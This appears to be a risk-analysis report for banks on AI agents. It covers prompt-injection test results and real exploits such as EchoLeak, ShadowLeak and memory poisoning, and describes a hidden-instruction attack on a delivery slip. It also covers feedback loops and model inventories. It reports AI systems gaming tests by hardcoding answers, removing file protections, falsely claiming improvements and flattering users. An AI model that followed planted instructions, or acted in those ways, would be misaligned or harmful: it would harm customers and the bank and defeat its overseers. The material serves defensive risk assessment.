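In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public contest run by the security firm Gray Swan. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to redirect 13 models. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task and let the attacker write one part of the material the agent would read. In one, the agent was checking a user's email, and the attacker had to write a fake marketing message that made it mark a notice about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply.

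Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped write the paper, as did staff from the British and American government AI institutes, so the contest was only partly independent of the developers. Attackers could read the conversation and knew which action they had to cause. A merchant usually would not have these advantages, so the organisers treat the rates as an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve in a single turn. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas. Attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts against agents that call tools, as a bank's agent does, and in 2.51% of attempts against agents writing code.

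Developers publish their own test results in system cards, which accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, has four sets of results. One uses 1,130 attacks from a later round of Gray Swan's contest. For coding and for computer use, where the agent operates a screen, Anthropic used an automated attacker that improves with practice. For browsers, it used attacks by professional testers. Some results are for agents protected by probes, which inspect incoming material for planted instructions, or by "auto mode", which adds a filter on outgoing tool calls. OpenAI's card for Astra, published in September, uses 1,810 attacks from two rounds of the contest.

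| Test | Attempts | Defences | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public contest, Dziemian and colleagues | About 272,000 in total | None added by the organisers | Harmful action, usually also concealed from the user | 0.5% of attempts (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Opus 5 on contest attacks, Anthropic | 1, then 15 | None beyond the model | At least one successful attack | 0.2%, rising to 2.0% |
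| Opus 5 writing code, Anthropic | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | None, then probes | At least one successful attack in a scenario | 13 scenarios, falling to 4 |
| Opus 5 in a browser, Anthropic | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | None, then auto mode | Planted instruction worked, as checked by a program | 11 scenarios, falling to 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra on contest attacks, OpenAI | 15 per scenario | Safeguards on | At least one successful attack | 8.5% |

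The Opus 5 rows show the model with extended thinking, a setting in which it reasons at length before acting.

The success rate depends heavily on whether it is counted per attempt or per scenario. In the coding test without probes, only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in about a third of the scenarios. The second figure matters more to a bank whose merchants can try again with every dispute. The coding attacker had also practised on earlier models rather than on Opus 5, so the result may understate how vulnerable Opus 5 is.

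Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are not a sound basis for ranking the two models, because the two companies used different selections of attacks and different defences. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, appears in both cards, with an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts in Anthropic's and 27.0% in OpenAI's.

OpenAI's internal tests found much lower success rates for attacks. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, and 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-priority instructions. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded about 20 times as often as direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the previous generation. A bank that tested only what customers type into the chat window would miss indirect attacks, which the model resists less well.

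These results also go out of date quickly. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new models between 9 and 18 November. A bank that moves to one of them needs new figures, preferably from tests on its own agent.

### Attacks on products in use

In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's messages and files, leak private data. The recipient did not have to click anything. Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instructions in it, collected other material and encoded it in a request the attacker could observe. *EchoLeak* (2025), which shares its name with the flaw, presents the attack as the first such "zero-click" exploit in a production system.

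Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database lists it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the service and reported no known use of the flaw against customers. The only reported use is the researchers' demonstration, although Collard's article calls EchoLeak a "devastating reality".

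ShadowLeak, from the same year, worked in a similar way on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that users could connect to their Gmail accounts. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it had found. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request might never have appeared in the records of the user's browser or employer. If a bank's hosted agent were attacked this way, the bank's own network logs might show no sign of the theft. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. It is not known to have led to a campaign against users either.

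*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams compromised AI agents within ten days in July 2026. These were security research demonstrations, not thefts. The targets included Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, and one team used poisoned memory.

Attackers are planting instructions for AI agents on public web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) summarises two studies from April. Google searched an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month and found pranks and harmless guidance for AI systems as well as attempts to steal data or delete files. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Forcepoint found a page with full details of a PayPal transaction and step-by-step instructions for any agent able to make payments. It also found the same templates on several websites,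 which suggests that attackers share tools. By August, Underhill (2026) was reporting in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for use against agents.

Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, and a payment instruction on a web page does not show that any agent paid. But Google searched only public pages, so it would have missed a delivery slip sent privately to a bank. The lack of confirmed bank losses is also weak evidence of safety, because a decision caused by a successful injection can look legitimate in the file.

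### The comparison with fraud

Fraud teams are used to thieves who change tactics when the bank blocks the old ones. That experience is useful for defending agents, as is the habit of assuming that some attacks will get through.

A card thief who evades a fraud model gets one purchase approved, whereas the merchant with the delivery slip can choose any action the agent is able to take. He could use the same weakness to get a dispute closed this week and a customer's address next week.

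Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, argues that a defence that works 99% of the time is not good enough against prompt injection. He points out that parameterised queries, correctly applied, stop SQL injection every time, and that databases would be unsafe if the queries stopped only 99% of it. By contrast, a fraud model that caught 99% of stolen-card purchases would be excellent. A fraud manager can tolerate the misses because each one costs roughly the price of a purchase.

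Successful injections are also easier to reuse. The contest organisers tried 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 on the other models, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. Participants also found a template that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. With minor changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A bank usually keeps its fraud model private, but many banks may run agents on the same commercial language model, and a merchant can buy access to that model to practise attacks on it.

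Willison's standard is still stricter than some of a bank's agents need. The $500 limit in the card-dispute agent's permissions caps the bank's loss on any one credit. If the agent wrongly refuses a credit, the customer bears the loss, and the limit doesn't cap it.

### Whether better models will solve it

Some results suggest that attacks now succeed much less often. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In July, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in one of 14 scenarios of that kind after 200 attempts at each. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on browser tests in which attacks succeeded in none of 129 scenarios.

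The zero result depended on auto mode as well as the model. Without auto mode, attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. A bank that buys Opus 5 and builds its own platform around it would need equivalent defences to expect a similar result.

More capable models are not reliably harder to redirect either. In the same browser test without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 and in 0.93% against the less capable Claude Sonnet 5. Dziemian and colleagues compared models' attack success rates with their scores on a test of scientific knowledge and found a weak correlation (r = −0.31) that could easily be due to chance. How a developer trains a model seems to matter more. Resistance can also fall from one version to the next. According to cozypet, a personal technical site, Anthropic's own figures show that Opus 4.8 without safeguards resisted injection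 less well than Opus 4.7.

Training agents on more known attacks may not help, because even a large collection can consist mostly of one attack in different words. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. Tests built from old attacks can also miss vulnerabilities. Anthropic retired an earlier benchmark because its models were scoring near the maximum, but some attacks still succeeded in the replacement.

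David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be. In December 2025 OpenAI also conceded that it may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published with Claude Opus 4.5, called prompt injection "far from a solved problem". These statements are consistent with the lower rates of 2026. David C expects developers to make attacks rarer and less harmful, but doubts they can ever guarantee that none will work.

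His argument from how models process text does not show that attacks must remain common. A clerk also reads the bank's rules and the merchant's slip with the same eyes, and very few clerks would obey an instruction printed on the slip in pale type. A model could become as hard to fool as a good clerk without any built-in boundary between instructions and data. Even then, 50 copies of an agent would all miss the same attacks, whereas any of a bank's 50 clerks might notice something odd.

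Attacks on complete products would be better evidence than collections of old prompts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week bug bounty that Gray Swan was running in November against production agents, with prizes for successful indirect injections. Beam's developer, Reflection, is one of the bounty's sponsors.

For now, David C advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a risk that remains after every defence, and to reconsider using a language model where they cannot tolerate that risk. A bank might accept it for an agent that issues provisional credits of up to $500, but much less readily for one that can release wire transfers, which the bank may not be able to recover.

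## How an agent's outputs come back as its inputs

A feedback loop can amplify an agent's ordinary mistake on each pass, even without an attacker. Credit and fraud teams have dealt with simpler loops for decades, because their models' decisions determine which outcomes the teams see.

### Outcomes the bank never sees

A lender observes repayment only from the applicants it accepted. If its scorecard is too harsh on people who have recently moved house, the lender rejects them and never learns whether they would have repaid, so the data for the next scorecard contain nothing to correct the mistake. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem. The lender's decisions determine which cases have a label, meaning the recorded outcome a model learns from.

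Fraud teams have the same gap. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe a fraud model at eBay whose training data included 2.06 million approved transactions with a known outcome. Another 3.91 million had no outcome because an older system had blocked them. Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *SR-Fraud*, a study of payment fraud at Coinbase, point out that fraud a model misses shows up later, while a legitimate payment it blocks leaves no outcome to check. A fraud team therefore gets better evidence of being too lenient than of being too strict.

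Lenders' usual remedy is reject inference, which can rest on several kinds of assumptions about rejected applicants. The crudest is that all of them would have defaulted. Another method gives each one the outcome the current scorecard predicts, which copies that scorecard's mistakes into the new data. In parcelling, developers group rejected applicants by score and assume they would default more often than accepted applicants with the same score, by a margin someone has to choose. Reweighting counts accepted applicants more heavily if they resemble rejected ones. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that reweighting assumes a person's chance of default does not depend on whether the lender accepted them. The assumption fails if loan officers rejected people for reasons missing from the data, such as a court judgment.

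The lender cannot tell from its own records which guess is right. To find out, it would have to lend to a random sample of applicants, including people it would normally refuse, and *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) calls such a sample very costly. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues used one from Monedo, a consumer lender that accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. They compared nine methods with ignoring the rejected applicants, and only four ranked higher. Counting every rejected applicant as bad did worst, cutting the scorecard's chance of ranking a random bad borrower as riskier than a random good one from 80% to 67%. The best method, the team's own, raised it to 82%.

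Testing a scorecard only on accepted applicants can do more damage than training it on them. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, such a test gave an estimated default rate of 1.4% among the people the scorecard approved, but the rate among new applicants was about 21%. Outcomes analysis on a lender's own loan book can therefore look excellent because the scorecard has already removed the difficult cases.

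The eBay team tried a newer kind of guess, in which a language model wrote the code that rewards or penalises a fraud-blocking program during training, including for blocked payments whose outcome nobody knows. The team supplied the old scores that had led to the blocks and the newest model's scores, expecting the code to compare them. The final code ignores the old scores and relies on one of the newest, with thresholds that vary by type of buyer, so a current model's score stands in for the missing outcome.

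Across three targets for how much fraud to catch, the share of blocked money that was fraudulent was on average 3.4 percentage points higher with the resulting program than with one trained only on approved payments. But blocked payments have no labels, so the test presumably covered only payments that eBay had approved, and the gain is weak evidence of how the program would perform on the payments eBay had blocked.

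A firm can replace guesses about the cases its model rejects with evidence, but collecting that evidence costs money. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, a talk about the payments company Stripe, Manapat recommends randomly letting through a few payments the model would block, to see how they turn out. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) suggests favouring payments that would cost little or that the model is unsure about. A bank could do the same with its card-dispute agent by having staff investigate a small random sample of the claims it refuses.

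### When repeated retraining settles

A model can also change the outcomes it predicts. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use this example to introduce the effect in *Performative Prediction*. They ask what happens if the bank keeps retraining on data its last model helped produce.

Their main result is that retraining settles on a single model if

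ε < γ / β

Each quantity has a fairly intuitive meaning.

- Sensitivity, ε, measures how far the data move when the model changes. A high value means that a small change in the scorecard leads many applicants to behave differently.
- Strong convexity, γ, measures how sharply the model's loss, its total penalty for errors, curves upwards around the best fit. A high value means the data pin the model firmly in one place.
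- Smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or a data point changes. Despite the name, a high value means a less smooth loss, so a small shift in the data can pull the best fit a long way.

Each retraining shrinks the distance to the final model to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. If that ratio is 0.5, the distance at least halves every time, and less than a thousandth of it remains after ten rounds. If the ratio reaches 1, convergence is no longer guaranteed, and the model may keep changing with each retraining. In one of the paper's examples, it alternates between two answers forever. A fraud model could do something similar if thieves moved from electronics to gift cards, retraining made the model less strict about electronics, and the thieves then went back to electronics.

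Retraining can settle on a model that is accurate partly because its predictions change outcomes. Another example in the paper, recast here as lending, starts from a default risk of 50%. An applicant's characteristics raise or lower the risk by 10 percentage points, and the bank's prediction moves it further in the same direction, by a fifth of the effect the model estimates. Retraining settles when the estimated effect is 10/(1 − 0.2), or 12.5 points. That estimate is accurate, but 2.5 of those points come from the bank's own predictions. A model that estimated 16.7 points would have an even lower average error, because it would push applicants further towards default or repayment and so make them easier to predict.

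The condition loosens if part of the data does not react to the model. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), the sensitivity limit for retraining doubles when half of the data's response to the model is absent. This suggests that a bank could weaken the feedback loop by mixing independently checked cases into the training data.

Language models do not have strongly convex losses, so a bank cannot use either result to calculate a threshold for an agent. Both results still show that retraining is risky when the data change strongly in response to the model and too little else keeps the model from drifting.

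### Within a single run

In an agent's fastest feedback loop, which takes seconds, everything the agent writes in one step becomes part of the text it reads in the next. Suppose the card-dispute agent misreads a courier's record of an attempted delivery and writes that the boots arrived. Three steps later, the agent reads both the courier's record and its own mistaken sentence, and the mistaken sentence may well be the clearer of the two.

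Past mistakes can also make new ones more likely, an effect *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. Asking models to check their own work did not remove the effect. Showing a model only its most recent steps helped, but this is possible only when the model doesn't need the earlier ones, and a dispute agent needs the complaint it read at the start. The problem may be shrinking in newer systems. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the 2025 research found that self-conditioning disappears when a model reasons at length before answering, but not when the model is made larger.

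An agent can also drift by pursuing its target too well. Reward hacking means scoring highly on a measure without achieving the goal behind it. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) summarises the formal definition that Skalse and colleagues gave in 2022, under which a measure is safe from hacking only if raising the expected score can never lower the expected value of what people want. Few measures a bank would use meet that standard. For example, closing disputes quickly is desirable, but an agent can always close them faster by not reading the evidence.

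Reward hacking usually develops during training. In 2024 Alexander Pan and colleagues showed that it can also happen while a model is in use, with no change to its weights, and called this in-context reward hacking. They had GPT-4 rewrite tweets repeatedly to attract more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. GPT-3.5, working with tools, tried to delete protected files to finish its task.

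Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LCO*, ran similar experiments on four models that are now old. Toxicity rose during 55% to 85% of the tweet runs, depending on the model. About half would rise by chance alone, so the lower figure is weaker evidence than it looks. When the models had tools, GPT-4 judged that they behaved unsafely in 22% to 33% of runs. In one example, an agent told to delete tasks found that one was protected and tried to remove the protection, treating the safeguard as part of the obstacle. Nobody had attacked the agent, so filters that look for hostile text would have found none.

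Newer agents show related behaviour in programming. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, such as building a database, along with tests they could run as often as they liked. These visible tests covered features one at a time, while hidden tests combined them as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. One agent asked to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines of code that just looked up the answers to the visible tests.

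Giving the agents more steps did not reliably close the gap, and the worst gaps grew with the size of the task. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. An agent that tries but fails to make two features work together scores the same as one that memorises answers, and someone reading only the visible results could not tell either case from success. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if much of the problem were lack of skill. Wrong feedback is a separate hazard, and *COBALT* (2026) found that even the latest models it tested often adapted their code to faulty tests.

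### Through memory

When a run ends, the agent loses access to most of its text but keeps any notes it saved. Suppose the agent closes the boots dispute and writes that the merchant "provides reliable proof of delivery". A month later another customer complains about the same merchant, and the agent retrieves the note. It now needs less evidence to side with the merchant, and if it does side with them, it saves a second note that agrees with the first. Anyone reading the file would see two cases in the merchant's favor, although the second decision was partly based on the first note.

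Tan and colleagues found that an agent's notes to itself can lead it to block many more legitimate payments. They replayed 16,140 payments from Coinbase, 5% of them fraudulent, through agents that decided which to block. Some agents reviewed their past outcomes every week and wrote themselves lessons in free text. With GPT-5.4 as the model, the agent blocked 8.6% of payments without these notes and 41.4% with them. It caught more fraud with the notes, but at least 87% of the payments it blocked must have been legitimate, because only 5% of the sample was fraudulent. The share of payments blocked rose from 5.1% to 32.2% with Claude Opus 4.5 and from 6.0% to 14.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

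Tan and colleagues attribute this to lessons that were too broad or aggressive. Selective labels may have contributed, since missed fraud keeps giving reasons to be stricter, while wrongly blocked payments give no reason to relax. A dispute agent's notes will come to favour customers if only customers complain about its decisions, or merchants if only merchants send in evidence.

An attacker can use the same route for memory poisoning, which means planting text that an agent saves or retrieves and acts on later. In the delivery-slip attack, the attacker could use the pale type to ask the agent to record that the bank has verified this merchant's slips and that a courier's signature is unnecessary. The attacker need not ask for anything in the current dispute, and the agent might decide it correctly and still save the note.

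The planted text is then stored among the bank's records in the agent's wording, so it no longer looks like an outsider's. A filter that inspects incoming documents does not check it. If the bank later discovers the slip and deletes it, the agent's note remains. Other notes may by then repeat its claim, so removing the claim could require restoring the agent's memory to an earlier date.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this kind of persistence on ChatGPT in September 2024. A single injection from a web page planted an instruction in the product's long-term memory, and ChatGPT's Mac app sent the user's later conversations to Rehberger's server, including those unrelated to the page. OpenAI closed the route through which the data left.

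Planted text can do harm only if the platform retrieves it. A merchant can easily get his text retrieved, because the platform looks up notes by merchant and every note about him has his name on it. Attackers who do not know which search will bring up their text can write it to resemble the question they expect. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou and colleagues reported success in 90% of attempts after adding five texts for each target question to a collection of millions. They attacked a system that answers questions from stored documents rather than from an agent's notes, but the retrieval step is similar.

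### Through customers' ratings

Ratings work more slowly, because they change the agent only when the bank tunes its model. After that, deleting notes or starting a new conversation does not undo the change.

OpenAI encountered this loop in April 2025. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. The following week, OpenAI said it had added a training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

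Before the release, the model scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the model anyway, a decision it later called a mistake. Trial users' approval could hardly have revealed the problem, because the model had become too good at winning approval.

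OpenAI did not say how much of the change came from the ratings alone, so the episode does not isolate the loop's effect. It does show that a company with far more testing capacity than a bank can miss the effect, and that millions of users noticed it within days. People recognise flattery, but a bank's customers would be slower to report a problem, since few would complain about an agent that pays refunds too readily.

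Companies can create this loop without collecting ratings. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that when people publish the model outputs they like and developers train the next model on them, the process can be equivalent to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Users' choices act as an implicit reward, which the developer may find hard to control. The bank would create the same loop if it tuned its agent on past conversations that it counted as successful because the customer did not ask for a human.

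Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) argue in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* that firms should review a reward as rigorously as any other risk policy. For the dispute agent, that would mean checking who gives the ratings before checking how many there are. Only customers rate the agent, although each dispute is between a customer and a merchant.

### Between agents

Banks will often have one agent read what another has written. Suppose a second agent rates merchants for risk from the outcomes of past disputes. The dispute agent sides with the boots merchant, the second agent lowers his risk rating, and the dispute agent uses that rating as evidence in the next case. The agents appear to confirm each other, even though neither has received any new facts about the merchant.

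Using a second agent as a reviewer creates a similar problem. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024; a different Pan) set up two copies of a model, one as an author and one as a judge. The author revised each of 23 college application essays five times in response to the judge's comments and scores, and human graders scored the essays separately by the same criteria. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the humans'. By the last revision, the human scores were falling while the judge's stayed high.

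A third copy, which saw one essay at a time without the conversation, gave scores close to the humans'. The gap also became statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different amounts of the earlier conversation. The inflation seems to have come more from shared history than from using a model as judge. The effect was weaker in GPT-4, and both models are now old. Still, a bank that wants one agent to check another's letters has good reason to withhold the first agent's working notes from the second.

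For larger groups the evidence is mostly theoretical. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, models many agents built on the same language model. If the agents defer to one another, one agent's error shifts the others' behaviour, which shifts the first agent's again. This feedback increases the total harm from their separate errors by a "social multiplier" that rises with the degree of deference. If agents defer more under stress, they can start failing together without any common external cause. A compromised agent could also persuade others to misbehave, so separating their technical connections would not be enough. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet fitted its model to data from real agents.

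Agents can affect one another without exchanging messages. Trading agents, for example, react to prices that other agents' trades have moved. Aldridge and Krawciw used synthetic data to simulate two such agents crowding into similar positions, and the risk of both suffering large losses at once rose from 39.2% to 79.3%. Aldridge and Krawciw also cite simulations by Dou and colleagues in which trading agents learned to keep profits above competitive levels without communicating or being told to collude.

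### How a small push accumulates

A simple calculation shows why the strength of a loop can matter more than the size of the original error. Let *d* be a constant push in one direction, and let *g* be the fraction of any existing deviation that each cycle passes on to the next. After many cycles the total deviation approaches

*d* + *gd* + *g*²*d* + … = *d* / (1 − *g*)

At *g* = 0.5, the deviation levels off at twice the push *d*, and at *g* = 0.9, it levels off at ten times *d*. At *g* = 1, none of the earlier deviation fades, so the total grows by *d* every cycle without limit. The lending example from Perdomo and colleagues has this form, with a push of 10 points and *g* = 0.2.

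The bank tunes the dispute agent every few months on ratings from customers who prefer refunds. Suppose each round of tuning makes the agent credit an extra 2% of all disputes, beyond those that deserve a credit. The table shows the excess, in percentage points, for three values of *g*.

| Rounds of tuning | *g* = 0.5 | *g* = 0.9 | *g* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
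| 4 | 3.8 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 11.4 | 16.0 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 17.6 | 40.0 |
| Eventually | 4.0 | 20.0 | No limit |

If the bank handles 10,000 disputes a month with an average value of $180, an excess of 4 percentage points costs $72,000 a month before any reversals, and an excess of 20 points costs $360,000. The $500 limit in the agent's permissions doesn't prevent these losses, because each credit is within the limit.

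After two rounds, the three agents differ by at most one percentage point, which ordinary variation in disputes could easily hide. One of them has nearly finished drifting and another will never stop, but a validator could not distinguish them by measuring the excess at a single date. The bank would have to track the excess over several rounds, or simulate the loop before customers use the agent.

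The value of *g* depends largely on how the bank tunes the model. If each round starts from the version already in use, most of the earlier generosity carries over. If each round starts from the original model, generosity carries over only to the extent that the last version influenced the new ratings, for example by leading customers to expect a refund. Adding disputes that staff have checked against courier records would reduce both *g* and the push.

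Real loops are less regular than this. The push may weaken once most customers get what they want, and the excess can't exceed the share of disputes that deserve no credit. The formula is useful for judging which loops to worry about, but not for forecasting the agent's behaviour in a particular month.

### Loops that help

The same formula describes correction. If each cycle reverses half of the existing deviation, *g* is −0.5 and a constant push ends up at two-thirds of its original size. A thermostat works this way, and so does a scorecard that the bank recalibrates against actual defaults. If *g* falls below −1, however, each cycle more than reverses the last and the swings keep growing.

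Agents benefit from some loops too. Song, Moeini and Wang (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave models a numerical score after each answer and then asked them to try again with all previous answers and scores in view. The answers improved on tasks including number puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. They improved even when the same model produced the scores.

Park and Choi got nearly the opposite result. Their agent repeatedly changed a product and judged whether each change had helped. Simulated users, whom the agent could not reach, supplied the true answer. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse. When its own verdict decided which changes to keep, the agent later lost 19% of the best result it had reached. A stricter judge read the full text and every change, but 44% of the changes it accepted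 still made things worse.

Another of Park and Choi's experiments helps reconcile the two results. The same judge made no such errors on a task where the finished work itself showed whether it met the requirements. A model can check a number puzzle by doing the arithmetic, even if it struggled to find the answer, but it cannot work out from its own text whether users liked a change. This explanation fits creative writing less well, and Park and Choi's paper is a preliminary draft of a small pilot, so it is not settled which tasks a model can judge reliably. The explanation does match the essay results, where the model judge and the human graders agreed mainly about grammar and punctuation.

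Tan and colleagues at Coinbase ran the closest test of this idea in finance, because they compared two kinds of memory on the same payments. In the version that worked, a language model studied past mistakes but could only propose rules. An ordinary program checked each proposal against confirmed outcomes at least two weeks old, and accepted a rule for blocking more payments only if it was likely to be more precise than the agent's existing decisions. Accepted rules could change only borderline cases, and the program retested them every week. With GPT-5.4, the agent blocked 6.4% of payments, compared with 41.4% when its memory consisted of free-text notes. With Sonnet 4.6, the agent caught 7.3 percentage points more of the fraud than it did without memory, while blocking almost the same share of payments.

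Blocked payments still had no outcomes, so the program could not directly test a rule for releasing them. Instead, it used similar payments that the agent had rated slightly less risky and allowed, another use of reject inference.

The dispute agent gets some useful feedback from outside its own text: courier signature records, credits the bank later had to reverse, and refusals that staff overturned on appeal. This feedback arrives weeks late and covers a minority of cases, whereas star ratings arrive within minutes. A bank that tunes the agent on its most plentiful data will therefore tune mainly on the ratings.

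## Listing agents and ranking them by risk

A conventional model inventory would not show that the card-dispute agent reads its own old notes, or that the bank tunes it on customers' ratings. A scorecard's entry covers its purpose, inputs, outputs, limits, owners and validation dates. It needs little more, because anyone with the right version of the scorecard can work out any applicant's score. In the April guidance, SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC prescribe no fields and write only that an effective inventory holds enough information for the bank to understand its model risks, individually and in aggregate.

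### Why a model's name does not identify an agent

Suppose the bank runs two agents on the same version of the same commercial language model. One decides card disputes, and the other answers employees' questions about holiday allowance. If the inventory lists only model name and version, the two entries are identical, even though the agents differ in their instructions, tools, permissions and memory. The dispute agent reads documents from merchants and can credit $500 to a customer, while the holiday agent reads pages the bank wrote and can only display text.

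Even two copies of the dispute agent can start to behave differently. If the bank runs separate copies for customers in the east and west, each with its own case notes, a merchant might plant a false note in the eastern copy. Only that copy would then accept his delivery slips, although the copies are otherwise identical. The vendor's version number doesn't even identify the language model, because the bank has tuned the model since buying it.

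The bank can give version numbers to the instructions, the tool list, the permissions and each tuned model. The agent's memory changes with every case, so its entry can only list the memory store and the steps for recovering its contents as of a past date.

### Component, agent or business use

A bank also has to decide what each entry describes.

| Unit of record | Example | What it is good for | What it misses |
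|---|---|---|---|
| Component | The language model, or the program that extracts text from delivery slips | Finding every system that a faulty part affects | What the parts can do in combination |
| Whole agent | The dispute agent with its instructions, tools, permissions and memory | Working out what an attacker could make it do | Differences in harm between uses, and loops through other systems |
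| Business use | Deciding disputed card charges | Identifying who could be harmed and who is responsible | Links between uses, such as shared memory |

Records of individual components are closest to what banks already keep, but they would not reveal the attack in which a merchant hides instructions to the agent in pale type on a slip. The extraction program correctly passes on all the text in the slip, the language model usually follows its instructions, and the permissions correctly allow the agent to close disputes. Each component could pass its own review, and the agent would still close the dispute in the merchant's favor.

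A record of the whole agent would show that combination, but not that the complaints department also uses the agent to summarise old disputes, where a clerk might lose ten minutes to a mistake.

Supervisors have mostly chosen to organize inventories by business use. According to Mayer Brown, the OCC's November framework contemplates an inventory that links each use case to its owner, provider, permissions, deployment status, monitoring and fail-over arrangements (what takes over if the system stops). The state supervisors' framework also starts from uses. National Law Review advises institutions to know which business functions use AI, what risks each material use presents, and whether they built or bought the technology. This approach suits examiners because the law generally regulates how a bank treats customers, whatever software it uses.

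However, records organised by business use can hide a feedback loop. Suppose the bank trains its card-fraud model on dispute outcomes and counts a charge as legitimate if the dispute agent rejected the customer's claim. The dispute agent looks up the fraud model's score before it decides. Training on a wrong rejection lowers the fraud model's scores for similar charges, which makes the dispute agent more likely to reject claims about them. Fraud detection and dispute handling are separate uses with separate managers, so each record could be complete without revealing the loop.

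The most workable arrangement is probably to rank business uses, keep an entry for each agent that serves a use, and link each entry to the agent's components and to other systems that exchange information with it. Mayer Brown similarly advises banks that buy a service to treat each agent the provider deploys as a separate use case. A small bank with one purchased chatbot could fit its whole inventory on a page.

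### An entry for the card-dispute agent

The invented example below combines conventional fields with those in the OCC's framework. It also adds four fields, from "Untrusted text" to "Paths from output to input", for prompt injection and feedback loops.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Business use | Deciding disputed card charges |
| Owner | Head of card disputes |
| Purpose and limits | May decide disputes and issue provisional credits; may not close accounts or open records unrelated to the dispute |
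| Provider | Language model from an outside vendor, tuned by the bank; platform built by the bank |
| Version | Vendor's model version, date of last tuning, and version numbers of the instructions, tool list and permissions |
| Status | In use; last validated September 2026, next validation due March 2027 |
| Who can start it | Any cardholder who disputes a charge, directly or through an AI agent of their own |
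| Human oversight | Staff watch credits and refusals as they happen and can suspend the agent, but do not approve each decision |
| Monitoring and fail-over | Weekly report on credits, refusals and appeals; staff decide disputes if the agent stops |
| Untrusted text | Customers' messages; merchants' documents; merchant names in transaction records; couriers' comments; the agent's own case notes |
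| Tools and limits | Look up transactions (this customer's card only); read documents (this dispute only); look up fraud score; issue credit (up to $500); close dispute; reply to customer; search and save case notes |
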